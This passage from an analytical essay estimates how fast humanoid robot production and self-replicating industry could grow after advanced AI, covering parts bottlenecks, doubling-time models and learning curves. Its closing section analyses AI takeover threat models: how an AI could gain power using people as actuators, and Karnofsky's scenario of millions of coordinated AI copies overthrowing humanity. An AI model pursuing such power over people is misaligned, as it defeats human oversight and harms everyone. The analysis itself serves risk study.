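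Production of ordinary industrial robots would respond more slowly, because it is growing by only about 9 percent a year. With the same acceleration, it would grow 1.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year. If factories install about 700,000 industrial robots in 2027, as the IFR's forecasts imply, they would then install between 2.5 million and 10 million in 2030. The number in service would grow by roughly 20 to 50 percent a year and reach 10 to 20 million, compared with about 7 million without a shock. Even with a wartime effort, it would therefore grow much more slowly than AI compute does now.

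### Building the factories

Robot output can't rise far above its trend in the first months after demand jumps, because new factories take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China when money isn't a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more.

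Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes about 6 to 10 months in the United States. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

Tesla is now trying this with humanoids. It planned to build the last Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and start making its Optimus robot there in late July or August. Production had begun by late October, and customer shipments may start in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The conversion therefore took less than six months, but the start of production is weak evidence of when the line will reach full speed.

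Tesla designed its Optimus production line to make a million robots a year, according to Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots*. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was building several hundred a week in September and its suppliers could not keep up. At 400 a week, Tesla would make about 20,000 robots a year, or 2 percent of the line's planned capacity.

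Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warned investors to expect production of the Optimus robot to start slowly. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Optimus has 10,000 unique parts and an entirely new production line. If each part had a 99.99 percent chance of being available on a given day, all 10,000 would be available on only 37 percent of days. Manufacturers keep spare stock to avoid such stoppages, but for a new product they have little stock and few alternative suppliers.

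### Space and workers for 10 million humanoids

To estimate how many factories the world would need, Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, a plant that the American company Agility built for its humanoids. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that the plant can make 60 percent of its target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, similar to a car factory's 0.1 cars. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

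RoboFab actually makes only about 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, making the same 10 million humanoids would take 1.4 billion square feet of factory space. Low demand probably explains much of the shortfall, but nobody has yet shown that a humanoid factory can reach the assumed output per square foot.

Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people, based on the staffing of battery and car factories. RoboFab's staffing plan of 500 workers for 70,000 square feet would scale up to nearly 800,000 workers for 110 million square feet, though large plants should need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 is only about a quarter of 1 percent of the world's manufacturing workforce, so finding enough workers looks easier than finding enough parts.

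### Why gears could be the tightest limit

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, while a knee or shoulder has to move slowly and with much more force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies the turning force by 100, minus a small loss to friction.

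Precision matters because any looseness in the gears causes a position error that grows along the limb. If a shoulder joint has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand one metre away can be almost 2 millimetres out of place.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production of each kind of reducer by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

| Reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
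|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other joints that bear weight) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (elbows, for example) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | about 12 | 1 million |

A humanoid needs all three kinds, so the scarcest ones limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times production in 2025. This estimate assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world, including those that makers of ordinary robot arms need.

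Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Current output of torque sensors, which measure twisting force, and of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Output of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, would be enough for 1.5 million, and output of servo motors for about 4.5 million. These ceilings are probably too low, because public data on such parts are scarce. But if they are roughly right, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 20 times the current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, eight times that of torque sensors and twice that of servo motors.

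Reducers should be much easier to scale up than computer chips. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are expanding aggressively and accept low profit margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a demand shock, and think a shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

Manufacturing methods still need much improvement. *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on parts for a million robots a year, quotes Chen Xiangbin, who runs the parts maker Schaeffler in China. Chen says most companies still machine one common type of reducer, which is slow, but Schaeffler has found a way to stamp it. A single robot joint also takes dozens of bolts to assemble. These are ordinary engineering problems, and the car industry solved many like them, but each new process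 needs tools and testing before it can supply millions of robots.

### What the world could make by the end of 2030

After allowing for constraints on factories and parts, Denain and Rivière estimate lower humanoid production than past shocks alone would suggest. The figures below are annual production rates at the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| Machines | Made in 2025 | Achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
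|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | over 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoid makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years for rapid growth. Drone makers can respond sooner because they don't need purpose-built factories, and their scarcest part, the propeller, is much easier to make than a reducer.

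The number of humanoids in service would lag behind production. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year three years later, factories would make about 7.5 million humanoids, and fewer if growth started slowly and sped up later. Even if each one did the work of five people by running around the clock, 7.5 million would add only about 1 percent to the world's labour force.

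A jump in demand would still make a large difference to production. IDC expects shipments of a little over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). The low end of the achievable range is only slightly above Bank of America's forecast, but 10 million would be about eight times that forecast.

### Todd's billion robots a year

Todd gets a far larger number by estimating how many humanoid robots the world's car industry could make if it switched to producing them. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year. If each weighs 1,500 kilograms, their total weight is 135 billion kilograms, which equals the weight of 1.7 billion humanoids at about 80 kilograms each. Todd halves this to allow for losses in conversion, which leaves about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion.

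The demand for so many robots would come from their low cost. Todd starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 when the world makes 10,000 a year, and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, as happened with solar power. A 1,000-fold increase is about 10 doublings, so

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $11,000

or about the cost of making a car. Since a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000, then doubles that to $2,000 because precise movement may stay expensive.

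Todd expects a robot to eventually cost less than $1 an hour. A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year would double that, and electricity would add about 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but if that cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about a cent after six years.

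Costs may fall more slowly than assumed. Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030, Fortune reports. If production rises from 16,000 to 1.2 million over that time, the cost would fall by about 11 percent per doubling rather than the assumed 20 percent. At that rate, Todd's $100,000 robot would still cost about $31,000 after 10 doublings. With the same allowance for maintenance, it would cost a little over $2 an hour plus the cost of the AI, which is still far less than a worker's wage in a rich country. Demand could therefore still be enormous even if costs fall much more slowly, provided that the robots can do the work.

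### Kokotajlo's guesses

In a reply to Todd, Kokotajlo guessed that if people ran the scale-up and treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war, annual production might grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He guessed that if superintelligent AI ran it with governments' help, the world might be making a billion robots a year within about a year.

The wartime evidence supports much slower growth than the first guess. Kokotajlo based that guess on American combat aircraft, whose production seemed to have risen tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. A robot industry that grew tenfold in the first year and doubled in each of the next four would go from 10,000 robots a year to 1.6 million. At the 2.8-fold annual growth shown in the table for American fighters, reaching a billion would take about 11 years.

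Drones provide some evidence that production could grow faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kokotajlo guessed that Ukraine went from making a few hundred drones a year to several million within a few years of Russia's invasion. That would mean production grew at least tenfold a year, while the table shows world production growing only 1.32-fold. Both could be true because one country can expand quickly by buying motors and electronics that the world already makes. Humanoid makers can do the same while they are small, but at around 500,000 robots a year they would need every suitable reducer.

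Kokotajlo guesses that a superintelligence could transform an economy about five times faster than people did in wartime. He points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that Musk's company SpaceX has moved several times faster than its rivals, which suggests that ordinary companies are far from the limit. He reasons that a superintelligence should outperform the best human managers by at least as much as they outperform other leading industrialists. Shortages and regulations slowed wartime economies too, so on this view the fivefold speed-up already allows for them.

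A fivefold speed-up would cut the 11 years to a little over two, so production could reach a billion robots a year soon after superintelligence even if Kokotajlo is too optimistic about what people could do alone. But better management can't speed up every step equally. Suppose planning and fixing mistakes take up half of an eight-month factory project, and construction and installing machines take up the other half. Eliminating the time spent on planning and mistakes would make the project only twice as fast. To make it five times as fast, AI would also have to cut the four months of physical work to about seven weeks, by using more workers, prefabricated buildings or different machines.

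### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 100

The difference between 10 million humanoids a year and Todd's figure comes from two assumptions, each worth about a factor of 10.

| Assumption | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière's highest plausible figure for 2030 | 10 million |
| All the world's car factories make humanoids, at about 0.9 robots per car | 80 million |
| The same factories make about 9 robots per car, as in Todd's estimate | 840 million |

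The number of factories converted depends partly on how much time is allowed. Denain and Rivière look three years ahead, and Todd looks five. If output kept growing 3.5-fold a year after 2030, it would rise from 10 million robots a year to about 120 million a year by the end of 2032.

The number of robots per car is harder to settle. Todd's estimate compares weight, while Denain and Rivière compare floor space. Tesla's plans support the higher figure. The Fremont line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today (2026), and Tesla wants a million robots a year from the line that replaces it. Tesla also plans to make 10 million robots a year in Texas, about as many as Denain and Rivière expect from 20 plants of that size. But these are targets, and Tesla has missed ambitious ones before.

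Weight is probably a poor guide to how much work it takes to build a robot compared with a car, because much of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces such as body panels and seats, while an 80-kilogram robot contains dozens of motors, gears and sensors. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, from AI Frontiers, argues that humanoids and cars use broadly similar parts, such as motors, batteries and sensors. They do, but in different quantities. A billion simple humanoids would need about 22 billion precision reducers, and the world makes about 17 million a year. Car companies' huge capacity for cutting gears could help, but a robot's wrist can tolerate less play than a car's gearbox.

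A reader of Todd's notes makes a stronger version of this objection, arguing that the final factory is rarely the main limit, since car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and that complex robots also need careful calibration. The reader expects the move from hand-built machines to mass production to take 20 years. The industry has already moved faster than that. eWeek's *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* reports that the Chinese company AgiBot took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000 and only three months to make the next 5,000. The point about suppliers is stronger, as Tesla's experience with Optimus shows.

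Todd also gives a slower case, in which car factories turn out to be unsuitable and production only doubles each year. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion would then take 17 years. If people run the scale-up themselves, a few million to 10 million humanoids a year after three years is much better supported than a billion after five. Reaching a billion that soon would probably require AI to speed up the work, robots to help build the factories, or both.

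### Batteries and magnets

Batteries would not limit production at 10 million humanoids a year. Todd estimates that Tesla's Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour battery would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours. Ten million of these batteries would equal about 1 percent of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries the world makes each year.

A billion robots would need 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours of battery capacity, slightly more than the world's annual output. Smaller batteries that robots swap every two hours would cut the capacity in each robot by three-quarters, although the spares would offset some of that reduction. Robots that stay in one place could plug in instead. Batteries would also wear out quickly, because a robot working day and night would use the equivalent of about 1,100 full charges a year.

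Magnets could be a tighter limit, since the compact, powerful motors in most robots use neodymium magnets. If each humanoid needs 3 kilograms of them, ten million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes, roughly a tenth of what the world makes in a year. A billion would need 3 million tonnes, about 10 times what the world makes in a year. China makes most of these magnets, so other countries could run short much sooner if it restricted exports. Designers could use weaker magnets or motors without magnets, but the robots would be heavier.

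Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that none of the minerals that critics had suggested came close to being a serious enough limit to change the overall picture, but he did not say which minerals they were. The figures for batteries and magnets support that view for 10 million robots a year. To make a billion a year, mines and magnet factories would have to expand along with the robot factories, and new mines often take many years to open.

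### Hands

Hands could limit production or matter little, depending on what the robots have to do. Lambert reports that the hands on Tesla's robots have been breaking. A hand as complex as the one on Optimus could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would cut the current production ceiling from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 170,000. 张 describes an August 2026 meeting at which a supplier said that motors only 6 to 8 millimetres in size would need better materials and better manufacturing.

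Prices of simpler parts are falling quickly. Liao (2026) reports in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* that competition in China has halved the cost of robot hands, though prices of high-precision components have not fallen as much.

Many jobs may not need a humanlike hand. AI Frontiers suggests mounting tools directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip a drill or pull its trigger. In a debate with Cotra, Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs. That would shift some of the work from building robots to adapting workplaces. A new warehouse is easy to adapt, but a robot doing electrical work would have to work in old buildings as they are.

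### Repair

Robots that keep breaking down add little to the workforce, however many the factories make. Lee's example in the debate is a robot that would be commercially useless because a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory every week. In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, the trade journalist Levi Li (2026) thinks Chinese makers can already build robots at scale and must next show that the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough.

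Frequent repairs would be affordable if technicians could do them on site. A $200 repair every week would add about $1.20 an hour to the cost of a robot that works around the clock. This is several times what Todd allows for maintenance but far below most wages in rich countries.

Finding enough repair technicians could be harder. If 10 million robots each needed two hours of repair a week, the work would require 500,000 full-time technicians, at least four times as many people as Denain and Rivière expect the factories to need. Repairs would also use up scarce parts. If a quarter of the reducers in 30 million working robots wore out each year, replacing them would take as many reducers as building 7.5 million new robots.

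## How fast could robots multiply if robots built them?

If robots could do all the physical work of making more robots, growth would no longer depend on how many workers factories could hire. In a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling, and that later doublings would be faster. They call this an industrial explosion. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving has since reached a similar figure with much more detailed data, but expects several years of slower growth first.

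Davidson and Hadshar picture many factories that together can reproduce the whole system, with no single robot copying itself. One factory might cut gears, while another makes the machine tools that cut them. The mines, power stations and buildings have to multiply too, and robots are only a small part of the system.

### Why physical growth starts later

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after AI begins improving itself quickly. AI would first direct human workers, and robots would later take over the physical work. Physical jobs are more varied than AI research and involve real-world complications that purely virtual work doesn't.

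They also expect robots to improve more slowly than AI. By their estimates, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. The range for robots is wide because Goldman Sachs found that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 percent a year, after forecasting 15 to 20 percent. At the faster rate, robots would improve faster than chips, so their rate of improvement is a weak reason to expect slower growth, and the long time it takes to build factories is a stronger one.

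### Two estimates of the first doubling

The first estimate compares the value of factories and machines with the value they produce. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so

doubling time ≈ capital / yearly value added = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The note prints both amounts as billions, and a table in it has the fraction upside down.)

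Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth a little. The calculation also ignores the cost of human labour, roughly half of the total, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. They also think highly capable AI could run the factories well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

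The last adjustment matters most, because without it the estimate stays at about two years. It relies on differences in productivity between workers and between firms today. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. Together these differences suggest a sixfold gain, which Davidson and Hadshar reduce because new factories are hard to build quickly. But some of the best firms' advantage may come from better equipment, which good management can't provide quickly.

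Simple division also leaves out two effects that roughly cancel. New machines can help build others before the doubling is complete. If they started work at once, capital would grow by 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 0.693 / 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. But some output has to replace worn-out machines. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

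The second estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much, and skilled direction by AI might double that again, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

This is too fast, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, which the maker might spread over 10 years of production. If the number of robots had to double every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and its cost per robot would be 10 times as high. We can write this as

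240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f / T)

where T is the doubling time in years and f is the factory's share of the robot's present cost. If f is a fifth, T is 1.1 years. If the factory accounts for the whole cost, T is 2.0 years.

Davidson and Hadshar get the same range of one to two years from a rougher method that also allows for the extra cost of building factories quickly. They then assume that half the cost of a robot is for human thinking, which AI could do almost for free, and this brings the estimate back to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

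*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation and adds that outside investment could make the stock of robots grow faster than its own earnings would allow. That is true for a single company or country, which can buy machines made elsewhere, but not for the world as a whole, which is limited to the machines it produces.

### One year or a few?

In the note's summary, Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about a year, but in the appendix they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "on the order of a few years". They expect the time to be at the shorter end of their range because people would still be helping and existing factories could switch to making robots.

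They also point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. These are weak precedents for an industrial explosion, because each industry was small enough to get its steel, machines and electricity from the rest of the economy. An industrial explosion would also have to expand the industries that supply these inputs.

### Learning curves

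Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve measures this by how much the cost falls each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar express it as the number of doublings, n, that it takes to halve the cost. The two measures are related by

fall in cost per doubling = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

so if n is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21 percent.

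If robots do all the work, halving the labour and machinery needed to build a robot doubles the growth rate of the robot stock, because the same stock can build twice as many robots a year.

Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, so they collect figures from elsewhere:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
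| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% |

The estimated range for n is one to five. The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its data, and the figure for the whole economy is based on research spending instead of units produced. Bank of America's forecast for Chinese humanoid robots implies slower learning, with n at about six.

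### How growth could speed up

Suppose the first doubling takes one year, and the growth rate itself doubles every n doublings. Each doubling then takes r = 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before, so N doublings take

1 + r + r² + … + r^(N − 1) = (1 − r^N) / (1 − r) years

If n is 3, then r is 0.794, and the first four doublings take about 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Ten doublings, which multiply the stock about 1,000-fold, take 4.4 years instead of the 10 years they would take if each took 12 months.

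| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | First three doublings | Ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 4.4 years | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| No learning | 3 years | 10 years | 1 year |

Learning has little effect on the first three doublings but a large effect on the last three. If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, every time in the table triples, and ten doublings with n at 3 take about 13 years.

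The formula can't hold forever. With n at 3, it implies that an unlimited number of doublings would take less than five years, which is impossible on a planet with finite energy and materials. Learning would slow, or growth would reach some other limit, long before that.

Some acceleration still seems likely. Davidson and colleagues give about an 80 percent chance that robots building chip factories would be enough to make AI progress accelerate, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation. They reason that twice as many robots can build twice as much, so any improvement in the robots makes growth speed up. But growth might not speed up if the difficulty of extracting raw materials rises faster than the robots improve.

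On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the note argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall more steeply. The reply was that this would give growth a single boost without changing the slope of the curve. For example, learning 10 times as much from each robot would be like skipping the first 3.3 doublings. With n at 3, growth would be about twice as fast from the start, and 10 doublings would take two years instead of 4.4. The reader answered that a superintelligence might be able to keep making improvements after people no longer could. Neither side had data to settle the question.

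### A test with the whole economy

The first estimate counts American manufacturers' output, but much of that is food, medicine and other goods that can't help to build a factory. Its $5.4 trillion of capital also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on.

Binder fills both gaps in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) with input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other. The American tables cover 398 industries. Binder adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, and then calculates the fastest growth the economy could sustain if it reinvested everything it produced. The equation is

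(I − A − D) x = g B x

where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the equipment that wears out and B the capital required. I is the identity matrix, so the left side is what remains for new capital.

With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − a − d) / b. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of supplies (a) and 5 cents of equipment (d), and requires 75 cents of capital (b). Then g is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and output doubles in about 1.2 years. The calculation already accounts for a supply chain that uses more materials, which raises a, and for faster wear, which raises d.

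| Case | Plants run as in a national emergency | Plants run non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part of output consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two columns. These doubling times account for robots, computing, building delays and more expensive mining. If machines wore out in proportion to their use, growth in the non-stop case would be about 9 percentage points a year lower, and the 9-month doubling time would be about a month longer. A coarser version of the model gives similar results for other industrial countries.

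The model also shows why a robot's payback time is a poor guide to growth. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. But the economy takes about a year to double, because most of what it has to copy is factories, power plants and heavy machinery. At present working hours and ignoring construction delays, making labour free would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year.

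Even the 1.2-year doubling means growth of about 80 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that 30 percent is possible with help from AI, citing China's industrialisation, when growth reached about 15 percent in the best years. Binder's figure is far above China's rate, but in AI Frontiers, Binder gives a good reason why past growth may not be a limit. Countries now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. If factories could also build robots to work in them, it would make sense to reinvest far more.

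### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few machines and metals to grow that fast immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the change to an economy that makes enough. Binder measures the economy's size by its energy output, because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to expand.

If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. With 30 percent reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. These times are counted from when full automation is already possible, so they don't include the time needed to reach that point.

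The number of robots could grow much faster than the economy at first, because robot makers start from almost nothing and can use steel and electricity that other industries already produce. Later, further growth requires the whole economy to expand. In the emergency case of Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, when it is doubling about once a year.

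Reusing old buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for making robots, and people still need most of the rest.

### Would anyone reinvest so much?

In the discussion under Binder's first article, a reader pointed out that the economy produces things because people want them, and asked who would buy a car every other day. One reply was that the owners of automated factories could keep building for their own purposes, such as an arms race or a huge ideological project. Binder's answer is competition. Suppose two equally large economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the economy that reinvests everything would produce more than twice as much as the other.

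Rivals might therefore feel pressure to reinvest, but they could also agree on limits, or voters could insist on spending the gains. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months once the transition was over, according to AI Frontiers.

### Mines, power and chips

The main objection in the LessWrong discussion of the note was about raw materials. A reader pointed out that planning and building a new mine takes about 4.4 years, after more than a decade of exploration. The reply was that robots could double every year even if mines took three years to build, as long as each round of mines was eight times as large as the last.

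This would work once enough mines were under construction. But any mine that opened in the first three years would have to be under construction before the explosion began, so the first few doublings would depend on existing mines, stockpiles and scrap. A shortage of one metal could slow them.

Over a longer period, the cost of minerals looks less serious. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and each time it halves, miners must process twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the next several doublings. But mining is such a small part of the economy that costlier minerals would lower the economy's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment.

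Energy is a bigger problem. Making the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. Solar power avoids both problems but takes a lot of capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that a solar power industry with today's technology would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital. Running the economy on solar power would therefore lengthen the doubling time from about 7 months to 17 months, not counting building delays.

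The 7-month figure already includes a gain from removing capital that only human workers need. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* discusses this and other ways to speed up growth without new inventions, including copying the most productive plants and constructing cheaper buildings that don't last as long.

Advanced computer chips could be harder to scale up. A commenter on Binder's first article expected them to be the main obstacle, because the industry is very complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital that has to double, so the economy could make up for delays by building a larger chip industry. But Binder had not studied the question in detail, and conceded that a shortage might not show up in the data if chips were grouped into a broader category. A shortage of gears, which Denain and Rivière identify as the scarcest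 humanoid parts, could be missed for the same reason, since even 398 industries are too few to track each component.

### The part that improves slowest

Learning can speed up growth only if everything the system needs gets cheaper. Suppose that half the cost of the first doubling is for robots and machines, whose cost halves with every doubling. The other half is for buildings and power lines, whose cost halves only every 10 doublings. The first doubling takes a year and the tenth takes

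½ × 2^(−9) + ½ × 2^(−9/10) ≈ 0.27 years, or just over three months

By the tenth doubling, robots and machines cost about 500 times less than at the start, but this hardly matters because buildings and power lines account for almost all the remaining time. If everything had improved as fast as the robots, it would have taken 17 hours.

Jones and Tonetti describe the same weak-link problem in the wider economy. Davidson and Hadshar mention it as a major uncertainty in their estimate of how fast doublings could become. It matters less for the first doubling, because slow learning has had little time to limit growth.

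According to *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018), prices tend to fall faster in industries with longer supply chains, because each industry benefits from improvements by all its suppliers. So a robot with parts from hundreds of firms might get cheaper faster than a simple product. But a long chain can still cause delays, because one missing part can stop production even when prices are falling.

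### If some work still needs people

All these estimates assume that machines can do every job involved in making more machines. AI Frontiers argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people who lost other jobs could move to the remaining tasks. In the example where n is 3, that growth would take about three years.

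The argument is strongest if the jobs left to people are easy to learn. If robots still couldn't repair high-voltage equipment, for example, output could grow only as fast as technicians completed their training, however many people were looking for work. The robots would also have to be dependable enough to work unsupervised, and today's general-purpose robots are far from that.

How fast robots could multiply depends mainly on whether they can do the work in mining, construction and manufacturing. Automating the work of doctors and lawyers matters much less, because they don't build machines, and an economy could double its factories without automating either job.

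Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. That would be a judgment about technology, which economic data can't settle. In an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo writes that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculations are good evidence that factories could copy themselves in a year or two, but they assume that the robots needed to do this exist.

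### Smaller machines and the upper limit

Much smaller machines might eventually multiply faster. An object half as wide has an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface, so it can take in twice as much material for its weight. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the last stage of an industrial explosion to use nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale.

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast robots that build robots could multiply. In ideal conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in less than 10 minutes. But these organisms can't do everything the robots might need to do, such as build power stations or take instructions from an AI. Davidson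 and Hadshar treat doubling in days or weeks as a rough upper limit on speed, though a commenter objected that engineers might do better than evolution.

Binder's fourth article uses energy to estimate the limit. A solar power system designed to be light and to last only a year could, in theory, produce the energy needed to copy itself in about 10 days. With factories and delays included, the fastest doubling would take between 10 days and a month. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots and chips might take much longer to copy than solar panels.

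If AI developed nanotechnology early, it could skip large robots, and estimates based on today's factories would no longer apply. One LessWrong commenter suspected that a superintelligence would need only one laboratory and a few days. But nobody has built a machine that can copy itself and make complex products atom by atom, so there is no production record for estimating how long that would take.

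## Does an AI need robots to gain a decisive advantage?

An AI could probably gain a lot of power without robots, because people can do physical work for it. It would need robots or other machines to take over that work before it could survive without people. It is harder to judge whether an AI would need robots to beat an organised opponent, since human soldiers, machines or both could do the fighting.

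| Goal | Physical work | Who or what could do it | Does it need robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining control over people and institutions | The ordinary work of an organisation, such as running offices and servers | Employees, contractors, officials and supporters | No, if enough people cooperate |
| Defeating organised resistance | Holding territory, protecting power stations and data centres, replacing lost equipment | Soldiers, allied states and military machines | It depends on how many people fight, and for how long |
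| Surviving without people | Everything from mining to making chips and repairing the grid | Machines only | Yes |

An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage while still depending on people to survive. A government that commanded every army in the world would have one even if it relied on millions of people to run its power stations. Cotra similarly argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

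### People as actuators

Holden Karnofsky set out an early version of this argument in 2022. *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts from the assumption that AIs with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. Karnofsky then estimates how many there could be. If training such an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing used for training could instead provide

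10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

of AI work, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

The number of copies is believable. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 400 million copies, if anyone had such a model and used every chip at full speed. But the comparison with an army is misleading, because the copies can't stand guard or drive a truck.

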